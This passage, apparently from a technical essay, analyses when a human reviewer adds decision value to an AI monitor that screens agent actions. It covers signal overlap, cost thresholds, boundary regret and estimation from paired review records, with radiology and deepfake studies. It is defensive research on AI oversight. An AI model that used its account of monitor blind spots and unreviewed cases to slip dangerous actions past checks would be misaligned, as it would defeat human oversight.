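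Suppose the better expert is the monitor, the weaker one is the reviewer, and 750 of 1,500 actions are dangerous. Consider two possible reviewers, each right 60% of the time. The first is a copier, who repeats the monitor's verdict two times in three, at random, and reverses it otherwise. The second makes mistakes independently of the monitor's among dangerous actions and, separately, among safe ones. The table gives the number of dangerous actions in each group.

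| Monitor | Reviewer | With the copier | With the independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| flags | rejects | 400 of 500 (80%) | 360 of 420 (86%) |
| flags | approves | 200 of 250 (80%) | 240 of 330 (73%) |
| passes | rejects | 50 of 250 (20%) | 90 of 330 (27%) |
| passes | approves | 100 of 500 (20%) | 60 of 420 (14%) |

The copier and the independent reviewer have the same error rates when tested separately. Once the monitor's verdict is known, though, the copier's verdict never changes the probability of danger, so it is worthless, while the independent reviewer's always changes it. If allowing a dangerous action is three times as bad as blocking a safe one, it is best to block any action with more than a 25% probability of danger. The loss is then 600 units, whether the monitor works alone or with the copier. With the independent reviewer, the pipeline should also block the 330 actions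 that the monitor passes and the reviewer rejects. This prevents 90 × 3 = 270 units of loss from dangerous actions and adds 240 from blocking safe ones, so the total falls to 570.

How often the reviewer disagrees with the monitor also doesn't show whether the reviewer adds information. Cheng and Börgers describe a weaker expert who makes every mistake the stronger one makes and some others. With the same error rates as before, this reviewer disagrees with the monitor on 20% of actions, while the copier disagrees on 33%. Yet this reviewer adds information, because the monitor is right whenever the two disagree. If the monitor passes an action and the reviewer rejects it, the action is certainly harmless. At a cost ratio of 4, the best policy is to allow only those actions, which reduces the loss from 750 to 600. A rule that blocked whatever the reviewer rejected would block all of them.

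Amin and colleagues model judges whose information can partly overlap. Each judge averages a number of equally good, independent cues about an unknown quantity, and the judges may share some cues. Suppose a monitor averages 60 cues and a reviewer averages 30. If all the reviewer's cues are new, the review adds the equivalent of 30 cues. If the monitor has already used all of them, the review adds nothing. If half are new, the review adds the equivalent of about 8.6 cues, not 15, because the pipeline receives only the two averages and can't fully separate the new cues from the shared ones.

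### Why independence is not the best case

Cheng and Börgers prove that when two yes/no signals are each informative, there is always a better pattern of mistakes than independence, which is often treated as the ideal for a second opinion.

In the example, which has 1,500 actions, the monitor shares 200 mistakes with the copier and 120 with the independent reviewer. Suppose a third reviewer has the same error rates but shares only 40 mistakes with the monitor. When the monitor flags an action and this reviewer rejects it, the probability of danger is 94%, compared with 86% under independence. At a cost ratio of 3, the loss falls from 570 to 490. If this reviewer and the monitor never made the same mistake, their agreement would prove them right, and the loss would fall to 450.

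An independent reviewer's pattern of mistakes is exactly halfway between the copier's and the third reviewer's. A pipeline with an independent reviewer is therefore equivalent to one where a hidden, fair coin toss decides, for each action, which of those two patterns applies. An ideal user can't be worse off for learning how the coin landed, so the average loss under the two patterns is no higher than the loss under independence. The loss with the copier is at least as high as the loss under independence, so the loss with the third reviewer must be no higher. This argument works for any decision, so the third reviewer's pattern Blackwell-dominates independence.

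A reviewer who concentrates on the kinds of action that the monitor tends to get wrong can add more than one who reviews every action from scratch, even if both reviewers have the same overall error rates. Cheng and Börgers acknowledge that not every pattern of mistakes is achievable, and finding out which pattern a pipeline has requires records in which the monitor and the reviewer judged the same actions.

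### Two worthless signals that reveal everything

In the most extreme case, neither signal is useful alone. Suppose an agent is about to erase one of two databases. One is live and the other is a test copy, with equal odds of which is which. The monitor reads the command and reports which database the command names. The reviewer doesn't see the command but knows which database is live. If the agent is equally likely to name either, each report alone leaves the probability of danger at 50%, but the two together show whether the agent is about to erase the live database.

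Cheng and Börgers give an abstract version of the same structure. Each of two signals is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the state, but the signals always disagree in one state and always agree in the other. Cryptographers split a secret between two people this way so that neither can read it alone. A reviewer with such a signal would rank below every informative monitor on error rates, yet would add as much value as any source could, because the two signals together reveal the state.

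In practice, a human reviewer would normally read the command too, so their judgment would be informative on its own. The example applies more directly to a pipeline in which a person supplies only the missing fact.

### The running example with both signals

The reviewer with a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1% must add value in some problem, and we can calculate how much if we assume that the reviewer and the monitor make mistakes independently. Since 1% of actions are dangerous, the odds of danger start at 1 to 99. A flag from the monitor multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.10 = 9, and a pass divides them by 9. A rejection by the reviewer multiplies them by 0.50/0.01 = 50, and an approval multiplies them by 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505. Because the mistakes are independent, we can multiply the starting odds by both factors to get the odds after both verdicts. The table shows the results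 for 100,000 actions.

| Monitor | Reviewer | Dangerous | Harmless | Odds of danger | Cost ratio 10 | Cost ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | rejects | 450 | 99 | 4.5 to 1 | block | block |
| flags | approves | 450 | 9,801 | 1 to 21.8 | allow | block |
| passes | rejects | 50 | 891 | 1 to 17.8 | allow | block |
| passes | approves | 50 | 88,209 | 1 to 1,764 | allow | allow |

At a cost ratio of 10, the pipeline should block an action only if both the monitor and the reviewer object. The loss is then 99 + 10 × 550 = 5,599 units, or 0.056 per action. With the monitor alone, the pipeline does best by allowing everything, for a loss of 0.100 per action. At a cost ratio of 100, the pipeline should block an action if either objects. The loss is then 10,791 + 100 × 50 = 15,791 units, or 0.158 per action, down from 0.199 with the monitor alone.

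The reviewer therefore adds 0.044 at a cost ratio of 10 and 0.041 at a ratio of 100. At 10, the better rule is to block only the actions that both the monitor and the reviewer reject, so each releases some actions that the other would block. At 100, it is better to block any action that either rejects, so each adds blocks to the other's. Swapping the two rules would give a loss of 0.113 at 10, which is worse than ignoring both the monitor and the reviewer, and 0.551 at 100.

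### What holds without knowing the overlap

These figures depend on independence, which an organisation may have no grounds to assume. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) study a user who knows each signal's error rates but not how the signals' mistakes overlap. They prove that, with two states and two actions, this user can guarantee no more from several signals than from the best one alone.

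The proof uses the graph of catch rates against false-alarm rates. However much the two signals overlap, a user with both can reach every point in either signal's parallelogram and every point on a straight line between the two. In the worst case, the user can reach no other points. The expected loss from a two-way choice is linear on this graph, so it is lowest at a corner of the combined shape, and every corner of that shape belongs to one of the original parallelograms.

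In the running example, the worst case is a reviewer who rejects only actions that the monitor has flagged. At a cost ratio of 10, the pair would have the same loss as the reviewer alone, 0.060, so the reviewer would still add 0.040. At a cost ratio of 100, the pair would do no better than the monitor alone. In general, the reviewer is certain to add value only at cost ratios where the reviewer alone would do better than the monitor alone, which for this pair means ratios between about 2 and 22.

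When a pipeline has more than one decision to make, using both the monitor and the reviewer can guarantee a lower loss. de Oliveira and colleagues show that, with two states, the safest policy breaks a complex choice into two-way comparisons and uses the best signal for each. Suppose a pipeline must decide whether to block an action, at a cost ratio of 100, and whether to suspend the agent, at a cost ratio of 10. Needless blocks and suspensions each add 1 unit of loss. Using the monitor for both decisions gives a loss of 0.199 + 0.100 = 0.299 per action, and using the reviewer for both gives 0.570. Using the monitor for blocks and the reviewer for suspensions gives 0.259, regardless of how their mistakes overlap.

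This guarantee is a cautious standard. Under the theorem, ignoring the reviewer is optimal at a cost ratio of 100, even though the reviewer would reduce the loss by a fifth if their mistakes were independent of the monitor's. The standard suits an organisation that must set a rule before it has any data on how much the mistakes overlap, but collecting that data may well be worthwhile.

### Complements and substitutes

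Economists call two signals *substitutes* if having one makes the other less valuable, and *complements* if it makes the other more valuable. To classify a reviewer and a monitor, we compare the value the reviewer adds after the monitor with the value of the reviewer alone. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, apply the terms only when the comparison gives the same result in every decision problem, with ties allowed.

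They reduce the question to a Blackwell comparison between two lotteries. In one lottery, a fair coin decides which of the two signals the user sees. In the other, it decides whether the user sees both or neither. The signals are substitutes exactly when the one-or-the-other lottery dominates, and complements exactly when the both-or-neither lottery does. To see why, write V for the best expected payoff. The signals are substitutes if

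V(both) − V(monitor) ≤ V(reviewer) − V(neither),

and rearranging this gives

½V(monitor) + ½V(reviewer) ≥ ½V(both) + ½V(neither).

Börgers and colleagues find simple tests for whether two yes/no signals, each informative about two possible states, are substitutes or complements. The signals are substitutes only if two agreeing verdicts are no stronger evidence than the more persuasive one alone. The copier and the monitor meet this condition, but such pairs are rare because almost any small change in the joint probabilities violates it. The signals are complements only if two verdicts that each raise the probability of a state on their own fail to raise it, or even lower it, when they occur together.

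Two informative yes/no verdicts with independent mistakes never meet either condition, because agreement between them is always stronger evidence than either verdict alone. They are therefore complements in some decisions and substitutes in others. In the running example, they are complements at a cost ratio of 10, where the reviewer is worth 0.040 alone but adds 0.044 to the monitor. They are substitutes at a cost ratio of 100, where the reviewer is worth 0.480 alone but adds only 0.041.

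*Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives an example in which whether two signals are substitutes or complements depends on the question, not the stakes. Each signal has two parts. The first part answers one question completely, and the second helps with another question only when combined with the other signal's second part. The signals are substitutes if the user is rewarded for answering the first question, and complements if the user is rewarded for answering the second. A monitor and a reviewer could be in this position if each could recognise a destructive command alone, but each had only a different half of the information needed to recognise an unauthorised one.

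At a cost ratio of 10, the running example's signals are complements because the monitor alone is worthless. Even a flag leaves the probability of danger below the threshold for blocking. The monitor and reviewer together are at least as useful as the reviewer alone, so the reviewer must add at least as much to a worthless monitor as to no monitor. *All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) builds on this point and proves that, for a fixed decision problem, one signal can reduce the value of another only if it can change the decision by itself.

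Two signals that can each change the decision aren't always substitutes. Shah and colleagues give an example with three states, three actions and two independent signals. From one starting belief, each signal can change the decision in a different way, and seeing one raises the value of the other from 1/16 to 9/64. From another, both signals affect the same choice between two actions, and seeing one reduces the value of the other from 5/2 to 3/32.

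Börgers and colleagues describe another pair of complements, a weather forecast and information about the forecaster's skill. The information about skill is useless alone, but it shows how far to trust the forecast. Similarly, a reviewer who can't judge an action but knows which kinds of action the monitor handles badly may add value, but only because there is a monitor. When both signals are yes/no, if the information about skill is also even slightly informative about the weather, there is some decision for which the two are no longer complements.

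### Rankings that hold whatever else is available

Blackwell's order compares signals as if each were the user's only source, which can mislead an organisation that is choosing a second check. Suppose its monitor is right 80% of the time, and it can add either another AI that gives the same verdict as the monitor on every action or the independent human reviewer who is right 60% of the time. The second AI Blackwell-dominates the human, but only the human adds value to what the monitor already provides.

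The reversal depends on overlap between the two AI systems' mistakes. If the monitor's mistakes were independent of both candidates' mistakes, the dominant candidate would add at least as much as the other in every decision, because a user with the better signal could add noise to imitate the weaker one without changing the monitor's verdict. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) notes this and proves that adding the same independent source to two incomparable signals can make them comparable.

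Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, identify when one signal is more valuable than another in every decision and alongside any other signals. Every outcome of the better signal must either reveal the state or show which outcome the other signal produced, a condition they call *reveal-or-refine*. Whitmeyer and Williams (2026), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, explain that this is enough because a user who knows the state needs nothing more, and a user who knows the other signal's outcome can do whatever someone with that signal would have done.

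A garbling of the stronger signal doesn't meet this condition, because it matches only the weaker signal's error rates and not its outcome in each case. This matters if a third source reports the state in a code whose key is the weaker signal's outcome, because only someone with the weaker signal could then read the report.

By this standard, hardly any monitor makes a human reviewer redundant. A fallible monitor's verdicts don't reveal the state, so the reviewer is redundant only if those verdicts exactly predict the reviewer's verdict on every action. Even the copier isn't redundant in this sense, because it sometimes reverses the monitor's verdict, although it adds nothing to the monitor alone. The copier would become useful only if a third source carried a message about danger that you could read only by knowing when the copier had reversed the monitor's verdict. Such a message is easy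 to construct with cryptography, but it is implausible in a review queue.

A more ordinary risk is that the pipeline changes. The reviewer who knows which database is live adds nothing to a monitor that reports only that the agent is erasing a database. If an update makes the monitor report which one, the same reviewer can tell whether the agent is erasing the live database. An organisation that has found its reviewers redundant should therefore check again whenever it changes the monitor or adds another source.

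## When does the reviewer's extra knowledge change the decision?

A reviewer who knows something the monitor's output doesn't convey adds value in at least one decision problem. But a working pipeline has only one decision problem, with its own actions and cost ratio. In that problem, the reviewer's knowledge adds value only if their verdict can move the probability of danger across the threshold where the best action changes.

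### The threshold

If an action is dangerous with probability p, and allowing a dangerous action is c times as bad as blocking a safe one, the expected loss is pc from allowing the action and 1 − p from blocking it. Blocking is therefore better when p is above 1/(1 + c), which is 9.1% for c = 10 and 0.99% for c = 100.

In the earlier example, the monitor has a 90% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and the reviewer has a 50% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose their mistakes are independent and 1% of actions are dangerous. The reviewer can change what happens to an action only if the threshold lies between the probability that the action is dangerous when the reviewer approves it and the probability when the reviewer rejects it.

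| Monitor | Danger before review | After approval | After rejection | Cost ratios at which review can matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | 8.3% | 4.4% | 82% | 0.22 to 21.8 |
| passes | 0.11% | 0.06% | 5.3% | 17.8 to 1,764 |

At a cost ratio of 10, only flagged actions are worth reviewing. Even after the reviewer rejects a passed action, its chance of being dangerous is at most 5.3%, which is below the threshold, so the organisation could leave 89,200 of every 100,000 actions unreviewed and lose nothing. At a cost ratio of 100, only passed actions are worth reviewing, because a flagged action is too dangerous to allow even after the reviewer approves it. The reviewer knows the same amount in both cases. If a needless block counts as a loss of 1 unit, reviewing a flagged action is worth 0.41 units at a cost ratio of 10, and reviewing a passed action is worth 0.046 units at a cost ratio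 of 100.

Doctors can use the same reasoning to decide whether to order a test. National Academies Press' *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes patients with typical angina, who have a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An exercise test would raise that to 98% or lower it to 76%. Most doctors would treat the patient even at 76%, so the test is not worth doing to decide on treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing.

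An organisation can calculate the same two thresholds for a monitor that reports a probability of danger. If the reviewer's error rates are the same whatever the monitor reports, and the cost ratio is 100, a free review can change the decision for actions with a probability of danger between 0.02% and 1.94%. If each review costs a tenth as much as a needless block, only actions between 0.22% and 1.75% are worth reviewing. The pipeline should allow anything below that range and block anything above it, without asking the reviewer.

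### Boundary regret

Shah and colleagues, in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this condition into a score for each case. Let b be the belief before review, meaning the probability of each state given the monitor's output, and let a be the best action at b. Write u(a, b) for the expected payoff of action a at belief b, and V(b) for the highest expected payoff that any action offers at b. The reviewer's verdict r changes the belief to bᵣ. The *boundary regret* of the verdict is

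BR(r) = V(bᵣ) − u(a, bᵣ),

which is the expected loss from sticking with the original action after hearing the verdict. It is zero if that action is still best and positive if another action has become better.

The expected boundary regret equals the value of consulting the reviewer. To prove this, note that the beliefs after each verdict average back to b. For a fixed action, the expected payoff is a linear function of the belief, so the average of u(a, bᵣ) is u(a, b). This equals V(b), because a is the best action at b. Therefore

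E[BR(r)] = E[V(bᵣ)] − V(b),

and the right-hand side is the definition of the verdict's value. Since boundary regret is never negative, its average is zero only if no possible verdict makes another action better.

For example, at a cost ratio of 10, the pipeline would allow a flagged action if nobody reviewed it. The reviewer rejects 5.1% of flagged actions, and 82% of those are dangerous. Allowing a rejected action has an expected loss of 8.20 units and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.18, so the boundary regret is 8.02. After an approval, the regret is zero. The average regret per flagged action is therefore 0.051 × 8.02 = 0.41, which is the value of a review found above.

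The identity is much older than the name. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, defined the same quantity under the name "conditional value of sample information" and showed that its expectation is the value of the information. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove the crossing condition for a much wider class of action sets. Shah and colleagues describe their result as a form of this classical identity. They add a computer-checked proof and a way to estimate the score for a particular case and reader before the review.

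### Better predictions that change nothing

Audits of human expertise often score predictions by *log-loss*, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. In the running example, the reviewer's verdict reduces log-loss on flagged actions by about a third, from 0.287 to 0.195. At a cost ratio of 100, this improvement has no value because the pipeline should block every flagged action whatever the reviewer concludes.

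The two measures differ because log-loss combines the results of many decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that log-loss is a weighted average of the regret at every threshold t between 0 and 1, with weight 1/(t(1 − t)). *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) confirms this numerically to four decimal places. Log-loss can therefore improve because a forecast gets better at thresholds the pipeline never uses, and improvements at thresholds near 0 and 1 count most. The Brier score, which averages squared errors, weights all thresholds equally, so it has the same problem in a milder form.

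Shah and colleagues simulated an extreme case, using problems with two to ten states in which the model and the human received signals that were independent given the state. In one condition, they added a safe action with a payoff high enough that no human signal could make another action better. The human signal improved log-loss by 0.595 on average but had no decision value in any case. In another condition, where actions had to match the state, the signal improved log-loss by only 0.408 but had decision value in 37.9% of cases. The safe action guaranteed the first result, so the simulation shows that a large gap between improvement in log-loss and decision value is possible, not that it is common.

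### The chest X-ray experiment

To look for the gap among real experts, Shah and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays that five board-certified radiologists had each checked for five conditions. Each pairing of a radiologist with a condition is a separate task, which gives 25 reader-task pairs. An image classifier served as the monitor, and the majority vote of the other four radiologists was taken as the correct answer. Shah and colleagues calibrated the classifier on 30% of the images and used the rest, about 350 per pair, to estimate how far each radiologist's answer should move the probability of disease.

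They then calculated two numbers for each image: how much the radiologist's answer improved log-loss, and its boundary regret. They repeated the boundary regret calculation for three cost ratios, here the harm of missing a disease divided by the harm of a false alarm. The classifier, the radiologists and the images stayed the same throughout.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Mean correlation between predictive gain and boundary regret | Pairs with any boundary regret | Strongest disagreements with zero boundary regret |
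|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +0.477 | 25 of 25 | 11.2% |
| 5 | 1/6 | −0.051 | 25 of 25 | 28.3% |
| 1/5 | 5/6 | −0.112 | 7 of 25 | 97.4% |

The last column covers the 10% of images on which the radiologist and the classifier disagreed most. At a cost ratio of 1/5, treatment required a probability of disease above 5/6. The classifier rarely gave probabilities near that level, so even a strong disagreement almost never changed the action. Log-loss doesn't depend on the cost ratio, and the radiologists' answers still improved it by 0.387 on average.

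The negative correlation of −0.112 comes from only seven pairs. The other 18 had no boundary regret at all, which is better evidence for the argument than the sign of the correlation. The middle result, at a cost ratio of 5, is less stable. Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis with six versions of the classifier and eight radiologists, for 240 pairs in all, and found correlations of +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056. The order was the same, but predictive gain was now a weak guide to decision value at a cost ratio of 5, where before it had been no guide.

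Another weakness is that the experiment treats other radiologists' votes as the truth, so a reader who shares their mistakes counts as correct. It also estimates boundary regret from fitted probabilities. A stronger test would measure whether choosing cases by this score improves outcomes.

### Choosing which cases to review

Shah and colleagues ran that test on the same 25 pairs. They supposed that a radiologist could review only some of the images and compared several ways to choose them in advance. They used the best action given the radiologist's answer for each reviewed image and the classifier's choice for the rest. The table shows the average gain in payoff per image when the radiologist reviewed 20% of the images, where 1 is the payoff for getting the less important of the two diagnoses right.

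| Images chosen by | Cost ratio 1 | Cost ratio 5 | Cost ratio 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected boundary regret | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.003 |
| Closeness to the threshold | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.003 |
| Classifier's uncertainty | 0.144 | 0.149 | 0.000 |
| Expected predictive gain | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.000 |
| Random choice | 0.076 | 0.109 | 0.001 |

Choosing by predictive gain was only slightly better than choosing at random. Choosing by closeness to the threshold, which requires no information about the radiologist, achieved 88% of the gain from choosing by boundary regret at a cost ratio of 1 and 99% at a cost ratio of 5. An organisation that knows its cost ratio but has few records of its reviewers' verdicts could therefore start with this simpler method.

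Modelling the reviewer may still be worthwhile. Across the 240 pairs, the gain at a cost ratio of 5 was 0.156 with boundary regret and 0.125 with closeness to the threshold. Shah and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict directly which reviews would improve the outcome. A simple version gained only 0.070 at a cost ratio of 1, but a small decision tree gained 0.152, so a better-trained classifier might match boundary regret.

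### Disputed cost ratios and unreliable probabilities

Boundary regret depends on the payoffs, so using the wrong cost ratio sends the wrong cases to review. Shah and colleagues selected X-rays as if the cost ratio were 1 and then scored the results at a cost ratio of 5. With 20% of images reviewed, the gain fell from 0.191 to about 0.125, not far above random choice. The images selected under the two cost ratios were entirely different. With half of the images reviewed, the gain was about 0.21, below the 0.27 from random choice.

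Some disputes over the cost ratio don't change which actions are worth reviewing. In the running example, people whose estimates range from 30 to 150 can agree to review only the actions that the monitor passes. Someone who believes the ratio is 10 and someone who believes it is 100 will want to review opposite groups. Reviewing both groups doesn't settle their dispute, because when the reviewer rejects a passed action, the first person should still want to allow it and the second should want to block it. Shah and colleagues suggest calculating the results under each proposed set of payoffs, and regard the choice of payoffs as a matter of governance.

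The probabilities must also be reliable, especially near the threshold. When Shah and colleagues multiplied or divided the model's estimated odds by about 2.7 in one simulation, about half of the cases with no decision value appeared to have some. The same error had no effect in the simulation with the safe action, but when they instead distorted the probabilities estimated after the human signal, 23% to 40% of cases wrongly appeared to have decision value.

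In the running example, a small error in the estimated odds of danger could change one decision but not another. At a cost ratio of 10, the threshold for blocking is 1 to 10, and a flagged action has estimated odds of 1 to 11. If the true odds were 1 to 9, the pipeline should block flagged actions by default, and the reviewer's job would be to release harmless ones instead of stopping dangerous ones. At a cost ratio of 100, the threshold is 1 to 100, and an action that the monitor passes and the reviewer rejects has estimated odds of about 1 to 18. Blocking that action would be a mistake only if the estimate were more than five times too high.

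### When the reviewer can propose a third action

The calculation also assumes a fixed list of actions, but a reviewer may be able to do more than approve or reject. At a cost ratio of 100, the pipeline should block every flagged action, which costs 0.92 units on average because most of them are harmless. The reviewer's boundary regret is zero, so the verdict has no value in the choice between allowing and blocking. But if the reviewer can rewrite any command so that it does its job safely, at a cost of 0.2 units in time, rewriting every flagged command saves 0.72 units per command.

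The gain from a safe rewrite comes from having a new option, not from information about danger. If software could provide an equivalent option, such as running the command in an isolated copy of the system, the pipeline could have the same gain without a reviewer. An audit that considers just two actions undervalues the reviewer if only the reviewer can devise a safe rewrite.

A third action also moves the thresholds. With rewriting available at 0.2 units, the pipeline should allow actions with less than a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, block those with more than an 80% chance and rewrite the rest. A verdict now has value if it moves the probability across either threshold. The response can also vary smoothly, as when an organisation adjusts how much access an agent has. De Lara and Gossner show that any change in belief then alters the best response slightly, and that the value of information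 grows roughly with the square of the change. Every informative verdict therefore has some value, though a weak one has very little.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a rule for reviewers who correct errors. It ranks AI-generated answers by the probability of an error, multiplied by how easily a reviewer could repair it and how much harm it would do, and divided by the cost of review. They tested the rule on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 20%. The rule found slightly more wrong answers than ranking by the probability of error alone, and about 102 of them were repairable, compared with 43.

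The result depends on what counts as a repair. Park and colleagues used fixed rules, not human reviewers, to decide which errors were repairable. Their ranking left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of a claim, and it left more harm unreviewed overall when they weighted errors by severity. Such a ranking would be a poor choice for dangerous agent actions, because a reviewer who can't repair an action can still block it.

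### Rules based on the reviewer's accuracy

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) send a case to the reviewer if the expected loss from the review, including the reviewer's own mistakes, is smaller than the expected loss from following the model. In their example, a model predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. A missed warm day counts as a loss of 100 units, a false alarm as 3 and a review as 1. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" merits review if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a prediction of "too warm" if it has more than a 33.3% chance.

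When a reviewer gives only a yes-or-no verdict on a choice between two actions, this rule and boundary regret select the same cases if both use the correct error rates and review costs. In that setting, the best use of an informative verdict is either to follow it or to ignore it. But Yu and colleagues describe the reviewer by a single accuracy figure and assume that mistakes are equally likely in both states. The reviewer in the running example is 98.5% accurate but misses half of all dangerous actions. At a cost ratio of 100, their formula gives an expected loss of 0.14 units from this reviewer's mistakes on a flagged action, well below the 0.92 from blocking it. The true expected loss is 4.18 units, so an organisation that used the formula would hand over the decisions that this reviewer should not make.

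Yu and colleagues' experiment also shows that ranking errors better need not lead to better decisions. They trained a second model to predict the river model's mistakes, and it separated right from wrong predictions slightly better than the river model's own confidence did (0.889 against 0.869 for the area under the ROC curve). Yet using it cost 0.567 units a day, compared with 0.416 for a simple rule that sent low-confidence predictions to review. They note that the second model had to estimate risks near 1% from only 1,195 examples. Monitors for rare, very harmful actions face the same difficulty, because a high cost ratio puts the threshold where there are few errors to learn from.

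*When Should Humans Step In?* bases its rule for conference papers on squared error, which has no threshold. The rule favours aspects where human judgement varies in ways that the AI's assessment doesn't predict and where that variation helps predict the paper's score. When it could choose three aspects, the linear version always chose the rigour of the evidence, originality and significance. It never chose ethics, which fewer than 4% of reviews discussed, because an aspect that rarely varies explains little of the variation in scores. A rare danger could escape human review for the same reason, however harmful it was. The paper recommends that organisations always assign such aspects to a person, which in this test required one extra question per paper and had almost no effect on accuracy.

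## How can added value be measured from review records?

The worked examples so far have assumed the monitor's and reviewer's error rates and the overlap between their mistakes. An organisation has to estimate these for its own monitor and reviewers. For that it needs *paired data*, which are records in which the monitor and the reviewer judged the same actions independently and the true state is known. Ordinary review logs rarely qualify, because reviewers have often seen the monitor's verdict first and nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done.

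### The estimate

With good paired data, the calculation is short. Guo and colleagues call the quantity *agent-complementary information value*, or ACIV, and define it as

ACIV(V; D) = R(D ∪ V) − R(D).

The agent-complementary information value (ACIV) is R(D, V) − R(D), where D is one judge's decisions, V is a further signal, and R is the expected payoff of an ideal user who has the signals in brackets. If D is the monitor's output and V is the reviewer's verdict, the ACIV is the reviewer's added value. Guo, Hartline and colleagues had already proposed the same subtraction in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) to measure what people add to an AI's predictions.

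Applied to a reviewer, their algorithm has five steps:

1. For each action, record the monitor's output, the reviewer's verdict and the true state.
2. Fit a model that estimates the probability of danger from the monitor's output alone.
3. Fit a second model that estimates it from the monitor's output and the reviewer's verdict together.
4. On fresh actions, use each model's probability to choose between allowing and blocking at the given cost ratio.
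5. Look up what each choice pays in the true state, subtract the monitor-only payoff from the other, and average the differences.

If both outputs are yes or no, each model is a table of proportions, and the steps are the same as in the earlier calculation. That calculation used the monitor with a 90% catch rate and the reviewer with a 50% catch rate, and gave an added value of 0.044 per action at a cost ratio of 10. If an output is a suspicion score or a written review, regression or another machine-learning method replaces the tables, but the steps are the same.

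Step 4 needs fresh actions because extra information always seems to help on the items used for fitting. Suppose the cost ratio is 11 and the monitor has flagged 120 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Blocking them all loses 110 units, and so does allowing them all. Suppose a coin then replaces the reviewer and happens to come up "reject" for 6 of the dangerous actions and 55 of the harmless ones. Following the coin loses 55 + 4 × 11 = 99 units on these items, an apparent saving of 11. On new items it saves nothing on average. Cross-validation gives the same protection when records are scarce. The analyst splits the data into parts and scores each part with models fitted to the others.

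The probabilities must also be *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 5% of the actions given a 5% probability of danger are dangerous. Guo and colleagues prove that poor calibration in the two-signal model can lower the estimate by at most twice the average calibration error times the range of payoffs. This guarantee is weak for severe harms. At a cost ratio of 100, payoffs span 100 units, so an average error of 0.1 percentage points allows a shortfall of 0.2 units per action, about five times the reviewer's added value of 0.041. The bound also doesn't limit overestimates. If the monitor-only model is poorly calibrated, it understates the monitor's value, and the estimate wrongly attributes the difference to the reviewer.

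The estimate also depends on the fitting method. On one chest X-ray task, three standard algorithms gave values of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the same images.

### Checking every threshold

An organisation that can't settle on a cost ratio can repeat steps 4 and 5 for many of them without refitting anything. Guo and colleagues do this with *V-shaped scoring rules*. Each rule has a kink at some probability μ and pays according to which side of μ a forecast falls on. For μ up to one half, the payoffs are:

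| | Forecast above μ | Forecast at or below μ |
|---|---|---|
| State holds | 1 | 0 |
| State does not hold | ½ − μ/(2(1 − μ)) | ½ + μ/(2(1 − μ)) |

Being on the wrong side of μ loses 1 if the state holds and μ/(1 − μ) if it doesn't. This is the choice between allowing and blocking at a loss ratio of (1 − μ)/μ, so μ = 0.2 corresponds to a ratio of 4. With two states, a signal Blackwell-dominates another if it does at least as well for every μ, so nobody has to specify a payoff.

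The same sweep can show whether a reviewer adds anything to a monitor. If the reviewer's ACIV is zero for every μ, the review is worthless after that monitor. If ACIV is positive for some μ, plotting it against μ shows the cost ratios at which review might be worth paying for. These are estimates, and one curve can be slightly above another along its whole length by chance, so a claim of dominance needs a margin of error at each threshold.

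Guo and colleagues moved μ in steps of 0.01, which is too coarse for rare, severe harms. The first three steps correspond to cost ratios of 99, 49 and 32, and no step corresponds to a ratio above 99. A pipeline that guards against dangerous actions should space its thresholds by cost ratio instead.

### X-rays, deepfakes and house prices

The X-ray study used records from a large teaching hospital in Boston. The state was whether the patient had cardiac dysfunction, as judged by two blood tests. To get the human judgement, Guo and colleagues ran a rule-based tool over each radiologist's written report and recorded the result as positive, negative or uncertain. They trained five image models on 12,228 X-rays and evaluated them on another 12,229. The radiologists' judgements added information to all five models. Each model also added information to the radiologists' judgements, worth at least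 20% of the total value of all the signals together.

Blood tests are a better reference than the votes of other radiologists, which Shah and colleagues used. Reducing a written report to three categories probably discards some of what the radiologist knew, so the study may understate how much the radiologists contribute. But the study used the Brier score as the payoff, so the gain shows that the radiologists' judgements help at some cost ratios but doesn't show which. The study's threshold sweep ranked the AI models by how much each adds to the radiologists' judgements. VisionTransformer came first at every threshold and Inception v3 came last.

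Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then after seeing the prediction of an AI with 65% accuracy. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the information in the study. People's first answers contained about 15%, and their second answers contained about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions they had just seen.

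These percentages measure the value of each set of answers alone, so they don't show how much people would add to the AI. But knowing whether a video showed someone with dark skin was more useful alongside the AI's predictions than alongside people's answers. This suggests that people were already using information that the AI was not, and so would add something to its predictions.

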